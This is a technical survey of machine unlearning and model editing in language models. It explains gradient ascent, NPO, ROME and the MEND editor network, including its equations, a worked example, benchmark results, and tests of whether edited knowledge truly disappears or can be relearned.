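# Learned editor networks for removing unwanted capabilities from trained models

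## What an editor network is and what counts as removal

An editor network is a small neural network that takes in a request to change another model's behavior and outputs a change to that model's weights. Researchers train the editor in advance on many example requests, so that a later request needs only a quick calculation. Most editor networks are built to correct outdated or mistaken facts in language models. A few are used for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular data, facts or abilities without retraining it from scratch. People want unlearning for several reasons. European privacy law gives individuals a right to demand erasure of their personal data, authors object when models reproduce their books, and developers worry about models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

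A removal request can be as short as a name. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around 200 famous people, with instructions such as "Forgetting Stephen King". After the change, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Each name covers many facts, and the benchmark has 13,131 questions and other probes about its 200 people, around 65 for each.

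### Three ways to meet the request

A language model consists of numbers called weights, arranged in layers of matrices. The layers turn input text into a probability for every possible next word. During training, an optimizer measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process many times. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, using a smaller, chosen body of text. The base model is the finished model that somebody wants to change.

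Gradient-based unlearning runs the optimizer on the base model again for every request, using examples. The forget set contains examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains examples on which the model's behavior should stay the same. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the Harry Potter books as a forget set and articles from a fan wiki about the series as a retain set. Jin and colleagues were given no forget set for Stephen King, so they had the base model write passages about him and ran the optimizer on those.

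Gradient ascent is the bluntest version. It reverses the usual step, so that the loss on the forget set rises and the correct text becomes less likely. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the optimizer minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. This quantity has no lower limit, and nothing in it protects other behavior. Run for long enough, gradient ascent can wreck the model.

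Gradient difference adds a second term for the retain set. The optimizer now minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

and the number $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting to give up for how much preservation.

Preference-based unlearning borrows from methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another. Its best-known form, negative preference optimization (NPO), keeps only the rejected answers, which are the forget set. Writing $r$ for the probability that the changed model gives an answer divided by the probability that the base model gave it, the loss is

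$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

At the start, $r$ equals 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. As $r$ falls, the step shrinks toward zero in proportion to $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, so an answer that the model has already dropped eventually stops changing the weights.

All of these methods can update every weight or only a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Jin and colleagues compared the two options on Llama 3 8B, scoring the model by how much its answers overlapped with the right ones. When NPO updated all the weights, the score on the people it was meant to forget fell from 79.6 to 26.2, and the score on neighboring facts fell from 90.7 to 72.6. When NPO updated only a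 LoRA adapter, those scores fell to 69.7 and 86.7, so it did less damage but also removed very little.

Direct editing skips the long optimizer run over the weights and computes a weight edit, the change to add, at layers chosen beforehand. The standard example is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. ROME treats one matrix $W$ in a middle layer as a lookup table, in which a key vector standing for a subject retrieves a value vector standing for what the model recalls about it. The method first finds the key $k_*$ by averaging the layer's internal activity at the last token of the subject's name, over 50 short random lead-ins. Next, a brief optimization finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer without changing its idea of what kind of thing the subject is. A formula then writes the pair into the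 matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and using it reduces the effect of the change on them. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. ROME writes one fact at a time, so the King request has to be split into single facts. The first edit takes *The Shining* as the subject, its author as the relation, and "I don't know" as the new answer, and the next edit does the same for another book.

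MEMIT, ROME's successor, writes a whole batch of facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEdit (*AlphaEdit*, 2024) as an improved MEMIT for long runs of edits. Before adding a change to the matrix, AlphaEdit projects it onto a null space, the set of changes that give zero when multiplied by the keys of knowledge worth keeping. Lookups with those keys should then return the same results as before.

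An editor network is a kind of hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights or a change to them. In MEND, the best-known editor, small networks learn to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for a correction into a weight edit in a single step. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that training them takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for base models with more than 10 billion weights. Training an editor once so that each later request takes little computation is called amortization. Some editor networks don't need a gradient. The one in *UnHype* (2026) works on image generators and produces a LoRA adapter for a concept named in text, in one pass.

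*UnHype* is unusual among editor networks in aiming at removal. Most were designed to replace one answer with another, so much of the evidence on what they could do for removal is indirect. MEND's standard example is a model that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister and ought to name Boris Johnson. MEND's training rewards the new answer and penalizes changes elsewhere, but it does not test whether the old answer remains in the weights. Results on replaced facts are evidence of how precisely an editor works and how far its edits reach, but they reveal little about what the edit left behind. Li and colleagues partly address this by making a refusal the edit target, the output that the model should give after the edit, though this still replaces one output with another.

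### Suppression, removal and the retrained model

A model that answers "I don't know" may still contain the knowledge. One method that Jin and colleagues tried, rejection tuning, fine-tunes the model to give that answer to questions about the target person. On Llama 3 8B, the score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on filling in blanks in sentences from the person's Wikipedia page fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline direct questions, but most of the knowledge could still be retrieved by asking in another format.

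Suppression stops a behavior from appearing but leaves what produced it in the weights. After removal, the weights hold nothing from which someone could restore the behavior with little effort. Papers use these terms differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reserves "removal" for taking data out before training and for methods that closely imitate this, and it counts model editing as output suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds a level between suppression and removal, where a method has weakened the internal traces of the knowledge but not erased them. Papers often don't specify which level they aim for, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recommends that authors state whether they mean to remove information or to make it harder to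 access.

The usual ideal for removal is a model trained again from scratch without the forget set. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, $\mathcal{S}$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure, so that the ideal is $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S})$. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the ideal is a spread of possible models. A common definition, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, therefore compares probabilities. An unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ meets it if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

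$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{S}) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, someone who inspects the weights can hardly tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured how much retrained models differ from one another. They taught invented facts to small models of up to 1.7 billion weights, then trained matching models that never saw the facts to be forgotten. When they repeated the training of these matching models, the loss on a single fact in an unfamiliar wording shifted by at most 0.93 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in nine cases out of ten. An unlearning method can't sensibly aim to match a retrained model more closely than that.

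The retraining ideal suits deleted data well. The person who asks for deletion points to particular records, the retrained model never had them in its training data, and the law is concerned with the records themselves. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, accordingly call privacy the most viable use of unlearning. Even here, meeting the ideal removes less than people tend to assume. Suppose a blogger withdraws one post about Stephen King. A model retrained without the post can still name the author of *The Shining*, because thousands of other pages contain that fact, so the correct response is to change almost nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues call this "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for the larger aim of matching a model that was never trained on any example of the concept. For King, that would mean finding every page that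 teaches something about him, which Jin and colleagues compare to looking for a needle in a haystack.

The ideal is even harder to apply to a dangerous skill, partly because the skill's boundary is vague. Bogen and colleagues ask whether deleting "Spiderman" should include photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and a skill such as writing exploits for security holes similarly has no clear boundary with ordinary programming. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition works only when a behavior comes from a specific part of the training data, which may not be true of general capabilities. The more serious problem is that a model can rebuild a removed skill. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may work out a forgotten chemical synthesis by recombining the harmless chemistry it kept. Bogen and colleagues describe a smaller-scale example in CommonCanvas, an image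 model that can generate Mickey Mouse even though its only training images of the character came from personal photographs.

If the skill comes back that way, an unlearning method could match the retrained model perfectly and still produce a dangerous model. For skills, it makes more sense to measure what people can get the edited model to do and how much effort that takes.

### Four tests

Research on editing supplies three of the tests that the evidence on editor networks turns on, and unlearning research adds the fourth.

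**Success on the request** means that the model gives the edit target for a replaced fact or, for removal, that it no longer gives the old answer. The removal criterion doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Jin and colleagues found that rejection tuning usually produced refusals, while gradient ascent and NPO tended to produce a wrong answer. A score that checks only for the correct answer counts both as forgetting, though a user would much rather have the refusal.

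**Locality.** This is how little the edit changes behavior on unrelated inputs. Mitchell and colleagues measure it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{loc}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\right)\right],$$

the average distance between the model's predictions before the edit ($\theta$) and after it ($\theta_e$), on inputs drawn at random. Random inputs make for an easy test, since a question about Lionel Messi's team is a long way from British politics. The Jack Torrance question is harder, and Jin and colleagues wrote 11,379 probes of that neighboring kind.

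**Paraphrase generalization.** An edit made from "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" should also hold for "Who is the UK PM?". Missing a rewording is more serious for removal than for correction, because the content can still be recovered, and some methods make this more likely. NPO lowers the probability of a sentence, and since probabilities sum to one, other sentences become more likely. Shankar and colleagues describe how these can include paraphrases of the forgotten content. Yang and Yeung selected unlearned models that came acceptably close to the retrained one on the wordings used in training, then tested them on new wordings. The loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them, about three times the scatter between retrainings. Their screen for leftover knowledge rejected 77 to 87 percent of the models produced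 by gradient ascent, NPO and a related method. Methods that worked on the weights directly, such as subtracting the weight change caused by learning the facts, carried over better to new wordings but damaged facts that should have stayed, so there is a tradeoff between the second and third tests.

**Survival under further training.** This test involves fine-tuning the edited model and checking whether the old behavior returns. Recovery after a small amount of such training is called relearning. *RepSelect* (2026) used 801 passages to make a model forget the first ten people in Jin and colleagues' list, then let an attacker train the model on a random half of those passages and scored it on 164 fill-in-the-blank probes. Recovered facts are evidence of incomplete removal mainly when none of the attacker's 400 passages mentions them, because any model could learn the facts those passages state.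 Relearning can also happen without related text. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a little harmless, unrelated fine-tuning was enough.

Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a copy on any text. They can also run the model without the developer's output filters. If a company only hosts the model, outsiders can send prompts and read the replies, but they can fine-tune it only if the company sells that as a service. Suppression that withstands determined prompting might therefore be enough for a hosted model without such a service, provided that the company's own later training doesn't undo it. It isn't enough for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run the fourth test.

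## How an editor network turns a gradient into a weight edit

Fine-tuning a model on a single correction tends to teach it the new answer only for the exact wording of the question, change its answers to unrelated questions, or both. One remedy is to train the base model in advance so that ordinary fine-tuning steps work well on it. Another is to skip this training and instead train a second network to modify the update from each correction before it is applied to the weights. MEND takes the second approach, and much of its design responds to problems with two earlier methods.

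### Two forerunners

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, trained the base model itself. Their editor is plain gradient descent. It changes the weights in up to $k$ steps and stops once no other answer is more probable than the wanted answer $y^*$, which happens when

$$\ell_e(\theta) = \max_y \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \le 0.$$

The training, which they call Editable Training, looks for starting weights $\theta$ that respond well to this editor. Each training step makes a trial edit, which gives weights $\theta'$, and then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

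$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\max\left(0, \ell_e(\theta')\right) + c_{\text{loc}}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

The first term keeps the model good at its ordinary task. The second is positive when the trial edit failed, and the third grows when the edit changed predictions on other inputs.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random class to one test image. In a conventionally trained model, an edit shifted the error rate on the whole test set by an average of 1.77 percentage points, even with the best optimizer they tried. Editable Training cut that shift to 0.86 points, while the error rate before any edit stayed at 6.3 percent. Raising $c_{\text{loc}}$ tenfold reduced the shift further, to 0.65 points, but increased the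 unedited model's error rate to 7.2 percent. On German-to-English translation, the method more than halved the quality lost to an edit.

The main drawback of Editable Training is the extra training it requires. On CIFAR-10, it took about 2.5 times as long as normal training. Sinitsin and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing image classifier this way in under 48 hours on one graphics card, but every new base model needs its own run. The procedure also changes the model before anyone requests an edit. To limit that change, training must keep a copy of the original model in memory for comparison, and this copy takes up a lot of memory when the model has billions of weights.

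De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, left the base model untouched and trained a separate network, KnowledgeEditor, to predict the edit. A small text-processing network takes in the question, the model's present answer and the desired answer, and condenses them into one vector. Further small networks use that vector to adjust the fine-tuning gradient $\nabla_W L$ of each weight matrix:

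$$\Delta W = c\,\left(A \odot \nabla_W L + B\right).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, so $A$ works as a mask that strengthens some entries of the gradient and weakens others. $B$ is an offset, and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the whole change. To keep the network small, De Cao and colleagues build each of $A$ and $B$ from two vectors. They found that a version that ignored the gradient learned far too slowly.

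De Cao and colleagues trained the editor to make the new answer likely while limiting how much the model's predictions could change on other inputs. Whenever more than 90 percent of edits succeeded, they tightened the limit by a fifth. On question answering with BART-base, a model with 139 million weights, 94.7 percent of edits succeeded and the model kept 98.7 percent of its other answers. Fine-tuning all layers succeeded every time, but the model kept only 67.6 percent of its other answers. When they trained an editor with a limit on the size of the weight change instead, the model kept only 46.7 percent. A small change to the weights can evidently have a large effect on behavior, so an editor needs a training penalty based directly on behavior.

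KnowledgeEditor did not scale to large models. When Mitchell and colleagues tried it on four with 2.7 to 11 billion weights, at most 4 percent of its edits succeeded. They suspected that turning a sentence into a weight change was too hard for the network, and that a mask built from two vectors was too simple for a long correction. They also pointed out that KnowledgeEditor masks the gradient but does not take it as an input, although the gradient carries most of the information about which weights matter. They did not test these explanations separately, but MEND's design avoids all three problems.

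### The two vectors inside a gradient

MEND stands for Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition. The decomposition applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix. Suppose such a layer receives a vector $u$ and computes $z = Wu$. Backpropagation computes a second vector $\delta$ for each layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. Entry $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as $z_i$ rises.

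The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $u_j$ and contributes only to $z_i$. Raising it by a small amount therefore raises $z_i$ by $u_j$ times that amount, and the loss by $\delta_i u_j$ times that amount. For the whole matrix,

$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top.$$

This is the outer product of the two vectors, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of $u$. Such a matrix is called rank-1. The two vectors determine all of its entries, even if there are millions.

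For a matrix of width 4,096, the gradient has about 16.8 million entries, while $u$ and $\delta$ together have 8,192. This difference determines whether an editor network is feasible. Suppose an editor took in the full gradient and returned the simplest useful kind of edit, another outer product. Even a single linear layer would need a parameter for every pairing of 16.8 million inputs with 8,192 outputs. For width $d$, that is $d^2 \times 2d = 2d^3$ parameters, or about 137 billion, to edit one matrix. A linear layer that takes in only the two vectors and returns two new ones needs $(2d)^2$ parameters, or about 67 million. Writing that layer as a product of two thin matrices, as in a LoRA adapter, reduces the count to about 1.6 million at rank 100.

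So a MEND editor takes in $u$ and $\delta$ and returns two vectors of the same lengths, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The edited matrix is

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. A real request contains several tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes), and each has its own $u$ and $\delta$. The editor transforms each pair separately and adds up the resulting products. The total edit for one matrix can then have a rank in the tens or even around 100, which gives long corrections more room than KnowledgeEditor's fixed mask.

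The two output vectors do different jobs. If some other input $v$ arrives at the edited layer, the output is

$$\tilde{W}v = Wv - \alpha\,(\tilde{u} \cdot v)\,\tilde{\delta}.$$

The number $\tilde{u} \cdot v$ determines how strongly the edit affects this input, and $\tilde{\delta}$ determines the direction the output moves. If $\tilde{u} \cdot v$ is zero, the edit has no effect on $v$.

### A two-dimensional example

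Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that a correction produces the input $u = (1, 2)$ and the backward signal $\delta = (0.5, -1)$. The raw gradient is

$$\delta u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a step size of 1, ordinary gradient descent subtracts this matrix from $W$. For the correction itself, $u \cdot u = 5$, so the layer's output changes by $-5 \times (0.5, -1) = (-2.5, 5)$, as intended. The update also changes the output for an unrelated question that reaches the layer as $v = (3, 0)$. Since $u \cdot v = 3$, that output changes by $(-1.5, 3)$, 60 percent as much as for the correction.

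Now suppose that an editor turns the two vectors into $\tilde{u} = (0, 2)$ and $\tilde{\delta} = (1, -2)$. (These values are hand-picked for the illustration.) The edit subtracts

$$\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the unrelated question, $\tilde{u} \cdot v = 0$, so the layer's output doesn't change. For the correction, $\tilde{u} \cdot u = 4$, so the output changes by $(-4, 8)$, which is in the same direction as before but 1.6 times as far. A step size of 0.625 would reduce the change to $(-2.5, 5)$.

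The edit still has side effects. The raw step would have changed the output for an input of $(0, 1)$ by $(-1, 2)$, and the editor's step changes it by $(-1.25, 2.5)$, even with the smaller step size. The editor has reduced the disturbance for one kind of input and increased it for another. This helps if inputs like $(3, 0)$ are common and inputs like $(0, 1)$ are rare. The editor can learn which inputs are common only from the unrelated examples in its training data.

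In a real layer of width 4,096, a single outer product leaves the layer's output unchanged for inputs along 4,095 independent directions, compared with one in the example. But no choice of $\tilde{u}$ can change the output for the input being corrected without also changing it for another input that points the same way. Inside the layer, a question about an actor in *The Shining* is probably more similar to a question about its author than a question about football is. If so, the edit would be harder to keep from affecting the actor question.

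ROME's formula also multiplies a column vector by a row vector. ROME computes the row vector from statistics of Wikipedia text, whereas MEND's editor learns to produce one.

### Inside the editor

The editor joins $u$ and $\delta$ into one long vector $z$ and passes it through two similar blocks:

$$h = z + \sigma\left(s_1 \odot (U_1V_1z + b) + o_1\right),$$

$$g(z) = h + \sigma\left(s_2 \odot (U_2V_2h) + o_2\right).$$

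The first part of $g(z)$ is $\tilde{u}$ and the rest is $\tilde{\delta}$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices in the products $U_1V_1$ and $U_2V_2$ are thin, which keeps the editor small. Training adjusts them along with the vectors $b$, $s$ and $o$.

Each block adds a learned correction to its input. Before training, Mitchell and colleagues set $U_1$ and $U_2$ to zero and give $V_1$ and $V_2$ random values, so both corrections are zero and $g(z) = z$. With this identity initialization, an untrained editor returns the gradient's own two vectors. Training therefore starts from something close to an ordinary fine-tuning step, and the network only has to learn where that step should be different.

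The entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. This makes training slow and unstable, so MEND first rescales every entry to have mean zero and variance one over the training examples.

MEND shares one set of editor parameters among all the matrices of the same shape. Each block of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains a small network called an MLP, which has two matrices of different shapes, so two sets are enough however many blocks MEND edits. Each layer has its own scale $s$ and offset $o$, which let the shared editor adjust its edits for each layer, and its own learned step size $\alpha$.

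In the original experiments, MEND edited the MLP matrices in the last three blocks of models like GPT and BERT, six matrices in all. For BART and T5, which have an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output, it edited the MLP matrices in the last two blocks of each. All other weights stayed the same. This is an advantage when correcting a fact, but when removing one, the edit leaves in place anything earlier layers store about it.

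### How the editor learns

Each training example contains an edit, a rewording of it and an unrelated input. One example from Mitchell and colleagues' question-answering data changes the answer to "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" to South America. The reworded question is "In which continent is Mount Andrews located?", and the unrelated question asks which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to.

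A training step runs the original question through the base model, collects $u$ and $\delta$ at each editable layer, and lets the editor turn them into weight edits. With those edits temporarily in place, it computes two losses. The first is low if the edited model gives the new answer $y'_e$ to the reworded question $x'_e$:

$$L_e = -\log p_{\tilde{\theta}}(y'_e \mid x'_e).$$

The second, $L_{\text{loc}}$, is the KL divergence that Mitchell and colleagues also use to measure locality, computed here on the unrelated input. It is low if the edit barely changes the model's predictions on that input.

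The optimizer adjusts the editor to reduce $0.1\,L_e + L_{\text{loc}}$, and the next step starts from the unedited base model. Since the editor receives one wording of the request and the loss depends on another, an edit that works only for the exact words the editor received gets a high loss.

These losses don't include the old answer, so its probability falls only because the new answer takes up more of the total probability. Sinitsin and colleagues' stopping condition involves the old answer more directly, since it compares the wanted answer with the most likely alternative, but it is also met as soon as the wanted answer is as likely as that alternative.

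MEND's training is also much cheaper than Editable Training, for a reason that follows from what each method optimizes. Sinitsin and colleagues adjust the base weights $\theta$, and a trial edit of one step gives $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla\ell_e(\theta)$. To find out how changing $\theta$ would affect the edited model, the optimizer has to differentiate this expression, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \theta} = I - \alpha\nabla^2\ell_e(\theta).$$

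The last term is a second derivative, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. Computing such higher-order gradients takes a lot of memory, and Mitchell and colleagues could not run Editable Training on their larger models for this reason. In MEND the base weights are frozen, so $u$ and $\delta$ are fixed for a given example. Backpropagation goes from the losses to the edited weights, then to $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and finally to the editor's parameters, and it needs only first derivatives.

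### The original results

MEND's published results date from 2021 and the models are long out of date, but the results explain why later editor networks kept its design. They all test replacing outputs rather than removing capabilities. They measure edit success, the share of correct outputs on the edited input and its rewordings. For the two GPT models, the edit replaced the continuation of a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens generated by a small model. For the two T5 models, it replaced an answer in zsRE, a collection of short factual questions.

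| Edit success (%) | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | GPT-J, 6 billion | T5-XL, 2.8 billion | T5-XXL, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 55 | 80 | 58 | 87 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40 | 36 | 55 | 85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| MEND | 81 | 88 | 88 | 89 |

MEND barely beat fine-tuning on the largest model. Its lead was clearer on the GPT models, where it also did less damage than plain fine-tuning. On GPT-J, a MEND edit raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on other text by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning. On the T5 models, MEND reduced accuracy on other questions by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

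Editable Training outperformed MEND on distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights. It succeeded on 93 percent of edits, compared with 86 percent for MEND, and increased perplexity by less than half as much. MEND's main advantage was that it still worked on models more than a hundred times larger.

Mitchell and colleagues also applied several edits to BART-base at once by adding the separate weight edits together. The success rate fell from 98 percent for one edit to 89 percent for 25 and 67 percent for 125. (The paper's text gives 96 percent for 25 edits, but its results table gives 89.) Editable Training's success rate fell much faster, to 35 percent for 25 edits and 11 percent for 125. Several later editor networks, including MALMEN and RLEdit, are designed for large batches or long runs of edits.

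The ablations, in which Mitchell and colleagues took out one part of MEND at a time, show which details matter:

| Version of MEND | Edit success on distilGPT-2 (%) | Edit success on BART-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86 | over 99 |
| Separate editor for each layer | 86 | over 99 |
| Without rescaling the inputs | 2 | 97 |
| Without identity initialization | 27 | 94 |
| Changing only the shorter of the two vectors | 80 | 98 |

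On text generation, the editor was nearly useless without rescaled inputs and performed poorly without a sensible starting point. Sharing parameters across layers barely reduced its performance. When MEND edited the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, instead of the MLP matrices, success on GPT-J fell from 88 to 54 percent.

The scores in the BART-base column barely change, which suggests that short factual questions are an easy test. Results from a simple cache built by Mitchell and colleagues support this. The cache stored the model's internal state for the edited question and returned the new answer whenever a later question produced a similar state. On zsRE it succeeded on more than 99 percent of edits and MEND on 98 percent, with the same damage to other answers. On the Wikipedia passages the cache failed almost completely. Because the cache doesn't change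 any weights, a high success score on questions like those in zsRE doesn't show whether an edit removed a capability or only suppressed it.

MEND's edits also sometimes change answers they should leave alone. After Mitchell and colleagues taught a T5 model with 770 million weights that Opel makes the Astra, it correctly answered that Ford makes the Mustang but named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. They attribute this to the training data, where the unrelated inputs are chosen at random and so rarely include a closely related question whose answer should stay the same.

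### What later work changed

An edit's measured success depends heavily on how it is scored. Editing studies commonly give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. An early mistake therefore can't affect later tokens, and anything the model would have added after the answer isn't scored. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. MEND's success on zsRE fell from 97 to 29 percent with Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 98 to 72 percent with Mistral-7b. A standard fine-tuning method scored 56 percent with Llama, well above MEND, and 44 percent with Mistral, well below it. Free writing is also the more relevant test for removal, because a user reads everything the model produces, including whatever comes after a refusal.

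The fine-tuning baselines in editing research may also have been unnecessarily weak. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that many comparisons trained the model on one fact until it had memorized it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. When they instead cycled repeatedly through all 1,000 facts, as in normal training, the success rate of one fine-tuning method on Llama 3 8B rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. MEND's lead in 2021 is therefore poor evidence that an editor network would beat well-run fine-tuning on a long list of requests. MEND's tests with one edit at a time are unaffected, because they have no earlier edits to overwrite.

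MEND's basic design is still in use. *HiEdit* (2026) still gives each layer's editor the two vectors of the gradient, and adds a second network that chooses which layers to edit for each request. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same editor formula on Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B, which take in images as well as text. The MLPs in these models have an additional gating matrix, which Gu and colleagues leave unedited.

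They also tested MEND itself and found that its measured side effects depended heavily on which unrelated inputs they used. After MEND edited InternVL3.5, the model gave the new answer 95 percent of the time, and 96 percent of its answers to unrelated text questions stayed the same. When the unrelated question was about the same image as the edit, only 20 percent stayed the same. The corresponding figure for Gemma 3 was 63 percent, so the size of this side effect varies between models.

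An editor also learns from one fixed set of base weights, and every edit moves the model away from them. Gu and colleagues say this is why their MEND-style editor's score dropped to near zero after ten consecutive edits. Earlier, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) had found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that GPT-J lost MEND's previous edits almost as soon as they made new ones.

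The most useful result for anyone designing an editor for removal comes from a change to the losses. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) studied whether a model edited to learn a fact can also answer questions about its consequences. For example, a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister should also be able to give the year in which the prime minister was born. On questions whose answers did not appear in the new fact, Llama 3.2 1B was correct 9.2 percent of the time before editing and 8.2 percent after a MEND edit. MEND's training had rewarded only correct answers to rewordings of the fact, and its edits did not carry over to the consequences.

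Liu and colleagues kept the editor's basic architecture but replaced the reworded question in the first loss with questions about consequences. They also computed the gradient from the plain text of the fact instead of a question and answer. These changes raised the score from 8.2 to 19.3 percent with the same layers edited, and editing different layers raised it to 22.4 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from changing what the training measured.

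Liu and colleagues tested the new editor on a second set of questions, built around facts the model had already learned. It scored 64 percent when the people, places and relations were of kinds included in its training, but 17.7 percent when none were. An editor trained in advance saves work on later requests only to the extent that they resemble its training examples.

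## How a request to forget is written as an edit

Every MEND training example includes the answer the model should give after the edit. A request to forget Stephen King rules out naming him as the author of *The Shining* but doesn't specify what the model should answer instead.

Li and colleagues write the two goals in almost the same form. Let $f_0$ be the base model, $f_e$ the edited model and $X$ the set of questions that the request covers. For a question $x$ with old answer $y$ and new answer $y^*$, editing aims for

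$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x \in X, \\ f_0(x) & \text{if } x \notin X, \end{cases}$$

while unlearning aims for

$$f_e(x) \begin{cases} \neq y & \text{if } x \in X, \\ = f_0(x) & \text{if } x \notin X. \end{cases}$$

Editing and unlearning both leave questions outside $X$ alone. For a question inside $X$, editing specifies the output, while unlearning only rules one out. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an answer five tokens long, that leaves about $3 \times 10^{22}$ permitted answers, nearly all of them gibberish. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the two tasks differ partly because the right response after unlearning is sometimes unknown.

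### Raising the loss on the old answer

One way around the problem is to penalize the old answer instead of specifying a replacement. An editor trained this way would learn to lower $\log p(y \mid x)$, which has no lower limit, as in gradient ascent. Cutting the probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would reduce the loss as much as cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent. Every further tenfold cut would reduce it by the same amount, although no user would notice the difference.

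The gradient doesn't fade either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show this for a simple classifier. If $z_y$ is the score that the model gives to $y$ before it turns scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y \mid x).$$

Ordinary training pushes the answer's score up with a strength of one minus the answer's probability, so the push fades to 0.01 once that probability reaches 99 percent. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with the same strength. Its push is only 0.01 at a probability of 99 percent, but it grows to 0.999 when the probability has fallen to 0.1 percent, and it stays near 1 for as long as the optimizer runs.

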